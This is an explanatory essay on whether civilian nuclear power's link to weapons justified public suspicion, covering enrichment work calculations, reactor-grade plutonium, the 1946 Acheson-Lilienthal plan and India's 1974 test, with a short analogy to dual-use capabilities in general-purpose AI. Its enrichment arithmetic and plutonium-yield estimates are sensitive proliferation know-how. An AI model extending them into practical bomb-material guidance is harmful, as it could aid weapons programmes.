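# Whether the link to weapons justified suspicion of civilian nuclear power, and whether it justifies suspicion of general-purpose AI

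## The link between reactors and bombs, and what is in dispute

Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs both get their energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, releasing heat and more neutrons that split further nuclei. A power station keeps this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam, while a bomb lets it run away in about a millionth of a second. Much of the material, equipment and training serves both purposes, and people have argued since the 1940s about how much that should count against nuclear electricity. One side holds that the public was simply mistaken to connect nuclear electricity with bombs. The other answers that civilian programmes have given governments materials, skills and cover for weapons, as in India, which tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor.

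People now make the same argument about the artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies sell for many kinds of work. Some of that work, such as finding flaws in software, is as useful to an attacker as to anyone else. If people were right to suspect reactors, that is some reason to suspect these models, and if they were wrong, it is worth knowing where their reasoning failed.

A civilian nuclear programme is linked to weapons if it makes them easier to build, easier to justify or more desirable. The political scientist Nicholas Miller describes similar suspected links in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). A programme trains physicists and engineers and gives a country reactors, and sometimes fuel plants. It may also build up an agency that later lobbies for a bomb to increase its own budget or prestige. And it gives the government a peaceful reason to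 buy sensitive technology abroad. Miller accepts all this but thinks critics overstate the link, largely because other countries watch states with reactors so closely.

### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest part of a bomb to get is the fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Uranium-235 can sustain one, but it makes up only 0.71 per cent of natural uranium, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Most power reactors run on uranium containing a few per cent uranium-235, which is too dilute to explode. According to *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (Lovins, Lovins and Ross, 1980), a practicable bomb needs tens of per cent, and an efficient one about ninety.

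Enrichment means raising that share. In a modern plant, centrifuges spin uranium in gas form, and the heavier molecules drift outward. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands together and pass the gas from one to the next. The machines themselves don't determine the level at which the operator stops.

Most of the sorting needed to enrich uranium to 90 per cent, for weapons, has been done by the time it reaches 4 per cent, for reactor fuel. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, an ideal plant removes 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. To reach 90 per cent, it removes only about 167 more.

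Engineers do this sum properly in separative work units. Let F be the mass of uranium fed in, P the product and T the waste, and let f, p and t be the share of uranium-235 in each. The work is then

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out, so the feed is F = (0.900 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg, and the waste is T = 217.2 kg. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is 1.76 + 1,253.80 − 1,062.63, or about 193 units.

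If a plant already holds reactor fuel, part of that work has been done. Each kilogram of fuel at 4 per cent takes 5.28 units of enrichment work to make. The number of kilograms needed depends on how much of the uranium-235 the operator extracts from them in the second step. An operator who stops when the leftovers are as rich as natural uranium can feed them back in at the start. One who continues until the leftovers are at 0.3 per cent needs less fuel but does more work on it.

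| To make 1 kg at 90 per cent | Second-step leftovers at 0.711 per cent | Second-step leftovers at 0.3 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor fuel (4 per cent) needed | 27.1 kg | 24.2 kg |
| Work already in that fuel | 143.2 units | 127.9 units |
| Work still to do | 49.7 units | 65.0 units |
| Share already done | 74 per cent | 66 per cent |

The usual figure of about three quarters is therefore right on the first assumption and somewhat high on the second. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 units of enrichment work to produce. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, an amount commonly taken as enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800. A plant big enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore, with its machines rearranged, make material for about twenty bombs a year.

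The other route to a bomb uses plutonium from reactors. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium in a few days, so every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some. The plutonium sits in the used fuel among fission products, and Lovins and colleagues estimate that their radiation deters thieves for at least a century. Reprocessing removes that protection. Workers behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically. The separated plutonium is compact and safe to handle, and they estimate that turning it into a bomb would take days or hours. Generating electricity does not require reprocessing. According to an article in Scientific American, more than thirty countries have nuclear energy, but only France still recycles plutonium on a substantial scale, and it loses money doing so.

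Some types of reactor are easier to use for a weapons programme than others. A research reactor makes neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes, and does not generate electricity. It is small, some models run on uranium already enriched enough for a bomb, and a country can acquire one long before it has a nuclear power station. A power reactor makes far more plutonium, but as a by-product of generating electricity, on a schedule that the electricity company would rather not disrupt.

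The other distinction is the kind of water that slows the neutrons. Ordinary ("light") water absorbs a fair number of them, so a light-water reactor needs enriched fuel. Its operators must also shut it down to change the fuel, and outsiders can see the shutdown. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium without an enrichment plant. The common Canadian design can also be refueled while running, so its operator can remove fuel early, when the plutonium is best for weapons. Miller reports the general view that heavy-water and graphite reactors are best suited to making plutonium for bombs, and adds that light-water reactors, by far the most common kind, also make plutonium usable in weapons.

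Whether plutonium from power reactors is "usable" in bombs has long been disputed. Defenders of reprocessing said that plutonium from normally run power reactors would give only weak, unreliable explosions. Lovins and colleagues answered that governments could build full-power bombs from it with a more sophisticated design. They counted 30 tons of such plutonium a year, or 10,000 bombs' worth at 3 kg per bomb. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group writing decades later, counts 70 tonnes a year but only 7,000 bombs' worth, because it assumes 10 kg per bomb. Any total in "bombs' worth" is therefore a rough guide at best.

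### Safeguards and the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets the terms for civilian nuclear trade. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards. Operators declare what nuclear material they hold, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. The aim is to detect a missing bomb's worth of material early enough for other governments to act, since inspectors have no power to stop a diversion themselves. Article IV can also cover enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a country may come close to a bomb without breaking a rule and then leave the treaty at three months' notice.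 Mohamed ElBaradei, while head of the agency, called its basic inspection rights "fairly limited" and compared its budget to a local police department's, in remarks collected by WISE International. CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed in 2026 to other barriers: American security guarantees, which make allies feel less need for a bomb, and sanctions on governments caught building one.

### Who denies the link, and who asserts it

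The nuclear industry once routinely denied any link between reactors and bombs. *Power Plants & Weapons*, by Elmer and Harris, reports that in 1978 a spokesperson for the New England Power Company told protesters that nuclear power had no more to do with Hiroshima than electricity has to do with the electric chair. The comparison is poor because people worry that the fuel, not the electricity, could be used for a bomb.

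Patrick Moore, an early leader of the environmental group Greenpeace, made a better case. He wrote in the IAEA Bulletin in 2006 that he had once believed nuclear energy was "synonymous with nuclear holocaust". In a 2008 *Newsweek* interview with Fareed Zakaria, he said of Greenpeace that "we made the mistake of lumping nuclear energy in with nuclear weapons". Moore argued in the 2006 article that centrifuges let a country enrich uranium without first building a reactor, and cited Iran, which then had no working nuclear power station. He also argued that machetes had killed more than a million people in Africa in twenty years, yet nobody proposed to ban them.

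The centrifuge argument shows that a bomb-maker can do without a power station, but a power programme might still help. Iran is an awkward example for this argument because its government defended the centrifuges as a source of reactor fuel. The machete argument is a reason to oppose a ban, but not to oppose measures short of one. Moore himself wanted diplomacy and, where necessary, force to keep nuclear materials from destructive use.

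Victor Gilinsky, who sat on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s, took the other side. He wrote in 1978, in a line Miller quotes, that nuclear energy programmes offer "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". A US government report of 1946 had already found that bombs and civilian atomic energy depend on the same industry.

Amory Lovins, Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross went furthest in linking reactors to bombs. Their 1980 article argues that every fissile material in every fuel cycle can be used in a bomb, alone or with ingredients that nuclear power has made widely available, and that any government could carry out every step. They say accounting for the material is not a sufficient safeguard, because many bombs' worth a year could go missing from a large reprocessing plant within the measurement error. They call atomic energy "a-tomic, indivisible",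 meaning that its civilian and military uses cannot be separated. In *Peddling Nuclear Power* (1981), Lovins and Lovins made the same argument against the Reagan administration, with Iraq as a new example.

The 1980 article described the nuclear power business as rapidly disappearing, but Moore counted 441 operating plants in 2006. It also described bomb-making as within reach of "some technically informed amateurs", but no amateur has yet built a bomb. Its main technical premise has held up better, and even a leading opponent shared it. In January 1983 the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1983) printed excerpts from two papers given at the same symposium. In one, the nuclear engineer Bernard Spinrad called the connection between nuclear power and weapons "tenuous", first because almost no technical barrier to making nuclear weapons exists. Lovins and colleagues conclude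 from the same premise that all fission technology is dangerous, while Spinrad concludes that reactors add little to a danger that already exists. He adds that only institutions and a shared belief in restraint keep countries from building weapons, and that many countries had accepted nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons.

Which inference is better depends on how much easier a civilian programme makes building a bomb for a government that could build one without it. John Holdren, the physicist who wrote the other paper, thought the difference could be decisive. Once a country has a power programme, a bomb may take so little further effort and expense that its government would build one after a provocation too small to justify starting from nothing. Holdren called the connection "dangerous" but declined to conclude that nuclear power was intolerable. He thought the weapons risk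 should be weighed alongside all the other drawbacks and benefits when comparing nuclear power with other energy sources.

Michael Shellenberger, an American campaigner for nuclear power, has argued both sides of this dispute. In *Saving Power in Danger*, a speech to an IAEA conference, Shellenberger (2017) declared that "nuclear energy prevents the spread of nuclear weapons". As proof, he said that fifty-one nations have nuclear energy but only nine have weapons, and that South Korea has reactors and no bomb while North Korea has a bomb and no nuclear energy.

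Neither proof works. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have power reactors, so by Shellenberger's own count about one in seven countries with nuclear energy has the bomb, compared with two of the roughly 140 countries without nuclear energy. This crude comparison does not establish a link either, because rich industrial countries are more likely to have both. As for Korea, WISE International points out that North Korea made its plutonium in what it calls an experimental power reactor, based on a British power-station design, and that its reprocessing plant follows a Belgian one that served the civilian industry. South Korea once pursued a bomb in secret.

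Within a year Shellenberger had reversed his position. *For Nations Seeking Nuclear Energy, The Option To Build A Weapon Remains* (Shellenberger 2018) counted 26 nations building or committed to building nuclear plants and found that 23 had a weapon, had once had one or had shown interest. The count is generous, since it includes Slovakia because Czechoslovakia once sought a bomb. The article now welcomed the link, relying on a 2015 paper by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, who found that countries able to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel suffered fewer military conflicts. Such countries have nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having decided to do so. Shellenberger thought latency alone deterred attack, writing that "a bomb isn't even required".

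The Ecologist magazine called Shellenberger's reversal a backflip. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) treated it as an admission against interest, and so worth more than the same words from an opponent, but they rejected the argument for nuclear power built on it. They allowed that nuclear weapons may have made war less frequent, but only by risking nuclear war, and they called the idea that a power programme deters by itself ridiculous. Shellenberger still denied that power stations make a country want a bomb, but he now argued that an interest in bombs makes countries want power stations. If he is right, taking away a country's reactors would not end its interest in bombs, but it would remove some of the means of making them and most of the excuse for acquiring those means.

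### Belief, oversight, rejection

People who say they are suspicious of nuclear power may mean different things. They may believe that the technology raises the risk of nuclear war or terrorism. They may demand oversight through inspections, export controls or limits on particular plants. Or they may reject the technology as a whole.

The people quoted above differ on these points. Lovins and colleagues reject nuclear power because they hold that a policy against the spread of weapons is impossible alongside a commitment to it. Gilinsky and Sokolski press for oversight, with fewer exports and a condition that buyers have no capacity to produce nuclear explosives. Holdren states a belief and asks planners to give it weight. Shellenberger in 2018 accepted the weapons link without the belief. He held that the option of a bomb prevents war, and he wanted the industry to advertise it. Moore's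 machete example counts only against rejection. Much of the quarrel over whether the public was "irrational" comes from people refuting one of these positions and claiming to have refuted them all. Evidence strong enough to support a belief may be much too weak to justify rejection.

### The same question about AI

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on broad data, such as text, images and software code, that can do many kinds of task, including some its makers did not intend. That last feature is why it invites comparison with reactors. A company may train a model to repair software and find that the model can also break into software. A dangerous capability is an ability that could give serious help in causing large-scale harm, and the dispute is again over how far such capabilities come with the useful ones. Separability is how far the dangerous part of a technology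 can be left out while its benefits are kept. Using light-water reactors on imported fuel, with no reprocessing, is an attempt to separate the two, as is keeping weapons research out of a model's training data.

The physical facts are very different. A model has no ore and no waste, and nobody can weigh what has gone missing. A copy costs almost nothing, and anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, one whose parameters its makers have published. The comparison is only worth making case by case, with the same questions put to reactors, centrifuges and models:

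- How far does the civilian activity shorten the route to harm? The measure is the time, money and skill it saves over the best route without it. Spinrad and Holdren disagreed about exactly this.
- Can the dangerous part be left out? An enrichment plant is a hard case, since the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material, and a reprocessing plant an easier one, since most countries produce nuclear electricity without it.
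- Can outsiders see misuse in time? Proof that arrives after the bomb or the attack is of little use, so what counts is the gap between the first visible sign and the harm, and whether anyone is in a position to act within it.
- Who could carry it out? A danger open only to governments with an industry behind them leaves a short list of parties to watch and bargain with, and treaties and sanctions have some hold on them. They have much less on a small group with a laptop.

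## The 1946 plan to separate safe from dangerous atomic work

In January 1946 the US State Department took up an early version of these questions. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on controlling atomic energy, which gave the job to five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. They had unlimited access to the secret wartime project and worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. The group published its conclusions that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

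The consultants found that peaceful atomic work and bomb work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", since both use the same uranium, enrichment plants and reactors. They doubted that American secrecy would hold other countries back for long, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and countries were already building up the necessary industry and technology to raise their standard of living. A country with its own atomic plants would therefore have little to stop it from making bombs except its promise not to.

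### Why inspectors would not be enough

The usual proposal at the time was to outlaw atomic weapons and send international inspectors to enforce the ban. The consultants began with that idea and unanimously gave it up.

The basic problem was that inspectors would be looking for an unlawful purpose at a lawful plant. They would also need to know a fast-changing technology as well as the operators did. The consultants wrote that nobody can search intelligently for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard".

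Inspection would also have been hard to staff. Barnard and colleagues reported an estimate that one enrichment plant of the wartime type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check employees as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able engineers would take such a job, and expected governments to bribe or threaten some of those who did. They also thought Americans would find the prying as obnoxious as anyone else would. Worse, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

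Some of this has held up. In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while secretly working on an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium that the United States had used in World War II and then abandoned. The IAEA learned of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. But the consultants overstated their case when they saw "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. Inspectors have since worked for decades in dozens of countries that have no bomb, though it is hard to say how much inspection contributed to that.

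### Where they drew the line

The consultants proposed that a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run every dangerous atomic activity in the world. A government would then break the law simply by opening its own uranium mine, which they called a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what it meant to do with the ore.

The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits of it occur in relatively few places. The consultants noted that protection would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron worked as well.

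The 1946 plan called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, as it stood or after "subtle alterations". These were getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, and making the weapon itself. An activity was safe if, under only light supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted. In the table, "denatured" fuel means fuel mixed to make it unfit for bombs.

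| Activity | Who would run it | The consultants' reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The authority | Can make bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The authority | Makes bomb material, with power as a by-product |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority | Leads to weapons, but somebody must know what is possible |
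| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No risk that would justify limits |
| Small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Large power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations, under licence | Diverting the fuel would be slow and conspicuous |

The consultants admitted that the last entry was "more marginal". They also saw that the safe activities needed the dangerous ones, because denatured fuel had to come from the authority's own plants. For every kilowatt from a safe reactor, a dangerous reactor making the fuel would produce about one more, so nations and companies could run only about half of the world's atomic power. The plan therefore divided atomic power by who owned it, not by whether it could exist without bomb material.

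The authority would spread the plants around the world so that, if a country seized those on its soil, its rivals would have plants too.

These five people knew more than almost anyone outside the wartime project about how bombs and reactors were related, and they were more suspicious than most of the protesters who came later. They wanted to end national control of uranium mines. They mentioned a suggestion, which they called responsible, to bury the subject and make further work illegal, but they rejected it because they expected real benefits, especially in medicine and research, and because they thought nobody could police curiosity. They also rejected a complete international monopoly because they thought it would be too hard to live under.

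### Denaturing

The word "denature" comes from industrial alcohol, which manufacturers make undrinkable with an additive so that they can sell it freely. To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, an operator would mix in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The mixture would still work as reactor fuel but would not "readily lend" itself to explosives. Because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, no ordinary chemical process could separate them. Efforts to keep weapons knowledge out of AI models rest on the same hope, that something can stay useful for civilian work while being hard to turn into a weapon.

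Denaturing would delay a country that tried to make bombs from reactor fuel. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. Time magazine called their statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

That relied too heavily on denaturing, and the scientists said so within weeks. On 9 April 1946 the State Department released a statement by twelve veterans of the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and one other of the five consultants. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had such a plant. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but still possible.

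Denaturing works for uranium, and the dilute fuel in most of today's power reactors is denatured. But the uranium-238 that dilutes the fuel also turns into plutonium inside the reactor. The consultants had written that a safe power reactor, containing no uranium or thorium beyond its denatured fuel, would make no new fissile material. That cannot be right if the fuel is mostly uranium-238. So the safety of ordinary nuclear power came to depend on whether the plutonium in its used fuel was also unfit for bombs.

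### Reactor-grade plutonium

The first plutonium to form in a reactor is plutonium-239, the kind that bomb-makers prefer. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) gives the usual grades, which are less than 7 per cent plutonium-240 for weapons-grade, 7 to 19 per cent for fuel-grade, and 19 per cent or more for reactor-grade.

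Plutonium-240 is a nuisance in a bomb because its atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. These neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the material has reacted. Reactor-grade plutonium is also hotter and more radioactive, which makes it harder to work with. But plutonium-240 can also take part in the explosion, so it does not dilute plutonium the way uranium-238 dilutes uranium.

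J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1972, found that using reactor-grade plutonium in a bomb mainly raises the chance of a smaller explosion than the designer intended. It does not greatly change the size of the smallest explosion the bomb could produce, which would still be nuclear. *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009) reprints his article, first published in 1993, with an appendix.

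In 1962 the United States exploded a device in Nevada using what it called reactor-grade plutonium, which Britain had provided. The government kept this secret until July 1977. In 1994 the Department of Energy, in *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, added that the test was successful, with a yield below 20 kilotons. It refused to publish the mix of isotopes, saying this might help other countries build bombs.

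Jones (2013) notes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...* that the details of the 1962 test have caused some of the worst controversy. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, argues in *Plutonium* that the material evidently did not meet the later definition of "reactor grade". The association says the plutonium came from Britain's Magnox reactors, but this does not establish its grade, because the plutonium-240 content depended on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. The association gives figures of 17 or 25 per cent for Magnox plutonium, and adds that Britain removed the fuel much sooner when it wanted plutonium for weapons. The test may well have used plutonium better suited to weapons than what today's power stations produce, which makes it weaker evidence than people often claim, though the department says its conclusion also rests on its data from other tests.

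Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, put the opposing case in 2015, pointing out that no nuclear-armed state is known to have put reactor-grade plutonium in its arsenal. Britain tested a lower-grade mixture in 1953 and never adopted it, and in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade material. DeVolpi also suspected the American government of overstating the success of its 1962 test. Marsh and Stanford made a similar argument in *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium* (2006), calling the worry "overblown". They added that the reprocessing then planned in the United States would always leave the plutonium mixed with other elements. But chemists can separate plutonium from other elements, and the denaturing proposed in 1946 was meant to be something they could not undo.

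DeVolpi is probably right that a government with a choice would not choose reactor-grade plutonium for weapons. The Department of Energy agrees that it would complicate their design, manufacture and storage and expose workers and soldiers to more radiation. But the 1946 plan could separate safe from dangerous work only if this plutonium were useless to a government that was in a hurry and had nothing better. DeVolpi concedes that even a crude device might in theory work, and that a one-kiloton explosion would cause terrible destruction within about a third of the Hiroshima radius. The World Nuclear Association calls reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable for use in a bomb" but later says there is "no uncertainty" that it can be made to explode.

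The German nuclear scientist Günter Kessler, whom DeVolpi cites, made the one argument that could still justify the line between safe and dangerous work. He calculated that plutonium from normally used light-water fuel cannot make a weapon. American weapons designers, who can check such calculations against test results, disagree. Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called reactor-grade plutonium a reliable nuclear explosive in a lecture, *An inconvenient truth* (2020). Outsiders cannot check the secret data, but a safety rule should not depend on Kessler being right and the weapons laboratories wrong.

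Even if Kessler were right, the operator would still decide how long the fuel stays in the reactor. Power companies leave it in for about three years, but plutonium from fuel removed after a few months is much better for weapons. Britain designed its Calder Hall and Chapelcross power stations, which opened in 1956 and 1958, to sell electricity and make plutonium for bombs. The consultants had asked for reactors that were safe whatever their operators wanted, and a reactor does not meet that test if its operator can get better plutonium for weapons by removing the fuel early.

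### From ownership to promises

The plan never came into force. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it first. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it rejected the plan. Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject, but the Soviet Union might have rejected the original too. The original also let the United States keep making bombs for an unstated period, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

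In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different arrangement, Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations. The United States and other suppliers gave or sold research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted some inspection. Canada and the United States supplied India, after it made such a promise, with the reactor and heavy water it used for its 1974 nuclear test. The case for the policy was that Britain and the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so the United States could not hope to withhold the technology for long, and a promise with some inspection was better than nothing. The 1946 plan had also classed small research reactors as safe, but only on the assumption that an international body would own the mines, enrichment plants and fuel. Atoms for Peace left governments free to develop their own, which was close to the arrangement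 that the consultants had studied first and rejected.

The plan's failure also made its mistake about plutonium harder to correct. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and it proposed that an international authority study explosives so that it could move the line when the facts changed. Without that authority, the job fell to governments that had secrets to keep and industries to promote. The United States took 15 years to disclose its 1962 test. President Ford halted the commercial use of plutonium in the United States in 1976, and President Carter then banned reprocessing, but Britain and France continued it. Britain now holds about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, and in January 2025 its government decided to immobilise the stockpile and bury it.

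## India's 1974 test

The plutonium in India's first nuclear explosive came from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. It ran on natural uranium and produced 40 megawatts of heat, so it was the kind of plutonium-making reactor that the 1946 consultants wanted an international authority to own. Canada gave it to India as development aid.

### The peaceful-use promises

Canada and India signed the agreement for the CIRUS reactor on 28 April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asian countries. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid for the design, manufactured parts and supervision, and trained the staff, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. The scholars Abraham and Ramana quote a clause in which India promised that the reactor "and any products resulting from its use" would serve only peaceful purposes.

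The reactor also needed heavy water, and Canada had little to spare. The US Atomic Energy Commission approved the sale of 21 short tons (about 19 tonnes) after deciding that the sale was "in the interest of the national security". The contract allowed India to use the heavy water only "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", as the State Department (1970) later reminded its embassy. Unlike the Canadian clause, the passage the department quoted did not mention the reactor's products.

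Neither promise came with a right to inspect. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, and Canada had already committed itself to the project by the time it raised the question. In February 1960 the Canadian High Commissioner sent Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru a secret letter setting out the agreed terms. That April a Canadian diplomat showed the letter to an American official but did not let him keep a copy. The official's notes survive as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Under these terms, India would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel rods, although the letter's drafters admitted that nobody could tell it from plutonium made in the Indian rods beside them.

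The American replied that he thought the Canadians had no safeguards at all. The Canadian privately disliked the terms too. He explained that Canada had feared India would otherwise finish the reactor alone and load it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians expected the reactor to run badly on that fuel and damage their reputation.

### Fourteen years of signs

CIRUS started up in July 1960 and reached full power in 1963. In April 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay, so it could make and separate plutonium, and no foreign inspector was entitled to track the material.

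American analysts noticed the implications almost at once. The Hindu reports that in May 1964 the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that the reactor's operators were changing its fuel every six months. That interval was short for research but about right for producing weapons-grade plutonium. The bureau had no evidence that India was developing a weapon.

In October 1964, China tested its first nuclear bomb, two years after beating India in a border war. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, had just announced that India could build one within 18 months of deciding to. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an Indian bomb, but Bhabha persuaded him to accept work on a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and Shastri told parliament that such explosions could be used to dig big tunnels. The phrase came from abroad, where American and Soviet weapons laboratories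 were already promoting nuclear explosives for excavation.

Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS in June 1968 and were worried by what they found. They told American diplomats that some of the fuel had been in the reactor for a short enough time to yield weapons-grade plutonium, and that India could make up to 12 kg of it a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). India declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year. About two years later, Canadian officials noticed what they called a "blackout" of statistics on Indian plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

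The United States delivered its own warning in Bombay on 16 November 1970. It described the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives as "indistinguishable" from that of weapons, and said it would not accept any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use (Sisco, 1972, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*). Indian officials answered that they had no intention of making weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

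Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test in September 1972. On 18 May 1974, India detonated the device more than a hundred metres under the Rajasthan desert at Pokhran. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018) puts its force at 8 kilotons, a little over half that of the Hiroshima bomb. Two hours after the test, India's foreign secretary told the American embassy that India had carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, who led the design team, later admitted that the test "was a bomb".

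### How much plutonium CIRUS made

A reactor's plutonium output depends mainly on how much heat it has produced. Producing one megawatt of heat for a day requires splitting about a gram of uranium. Each split releases two or three neutrons. One keeps the chain reaction going, and in a natural-uranium reactor, slightly less than one of the others, on average, produces a plutonium atom. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor therefore makes about 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day.

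At full power all year, a 40-megawatt reactor would produce 40 × 365 = 14,600 megawatt-days. Research reactors produce less than their maximum because they have to stop for refuelling, repairs and experiments. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives a range of 6.6 to 10.5 kg of plutonium a year for CIRUS, assuming it ran 50 to 80 per cent of the time. That works out at 0.9 grams per megawatt-day.

| Share of the year at full power | Megawatt-days | Plutonium at 0.9 g each | Plutonium at 1 g each |
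| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 7,300 | 6.6 kg | 7.3 kg |
| 60 per cent | 8,760 | 7.9 kg | 8.8 kg |
| 80 per cent | 11,680 | 10.5 kg | 11.7 kg |

The Canadian inspectors' figure of 12 kg is thus what one would expect from a good year. *Nuclear industry leads public policymaking on plutonium in Canada* (Edwards and O'Donnell, 2024) cites the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium for one device. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg. So CIRUS could make enough for a first device in six months to a year, though the used fuel then had to cool before anyone could reprocess it.

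Ten years at 9 to 12 kg a year comes to 90 to 120 kg. Shortly after the test, Canadian officials estimated that India had 50 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium from the Trombay reactor. The official responsible thought the true figure was near the top of that range or above it, according to a cable from the Ottawa embassy to the State Department (1974). The Canadians called their estimate close to a guess, but even 50 kg would make six bombs by the IAEA's measure, and India had had enough plutonium for years by the time of the test.

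### Why American intelligence missed it

American analysts understood fairly well what India could do, but they could not establish whether its government had decided to test a nuclear device. At the start of 1972 several secret sources reported that a test was coming. The State Department's intelligence bureau responded in January that India could hide a test underground, for example in an abandoned mine, and that the United States was giving the matter so little attention that an attempt to conceal one "may well succeed". In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test and would use the Thar Desert. He was right about the desert and nearly right about the decision, but the Americans discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official one. In August the intelligence agencies jointly put the odds of a decision to test at "roughly even".

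The Intelligence Community Staff, which served the director of central intelligence, investigated the failure to foresee the test and reported its findings in *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974). Much of the report is still secret, but the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) publishes the released parts alongside cables from the period. The investigators found "no sense of urgency", which they thought might reflect policymakers' attitudes. The amount of analysis on India's programme fell in October 1972, a month after Gandhi's approval, and stayed low until the test. Analysts assumed that somebody else was responsible for finding out what India intended. They requested satellite photographs but never asked the photo interpreters to study them. The archive's editor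 infers that the photographs showed the desert around the test site.

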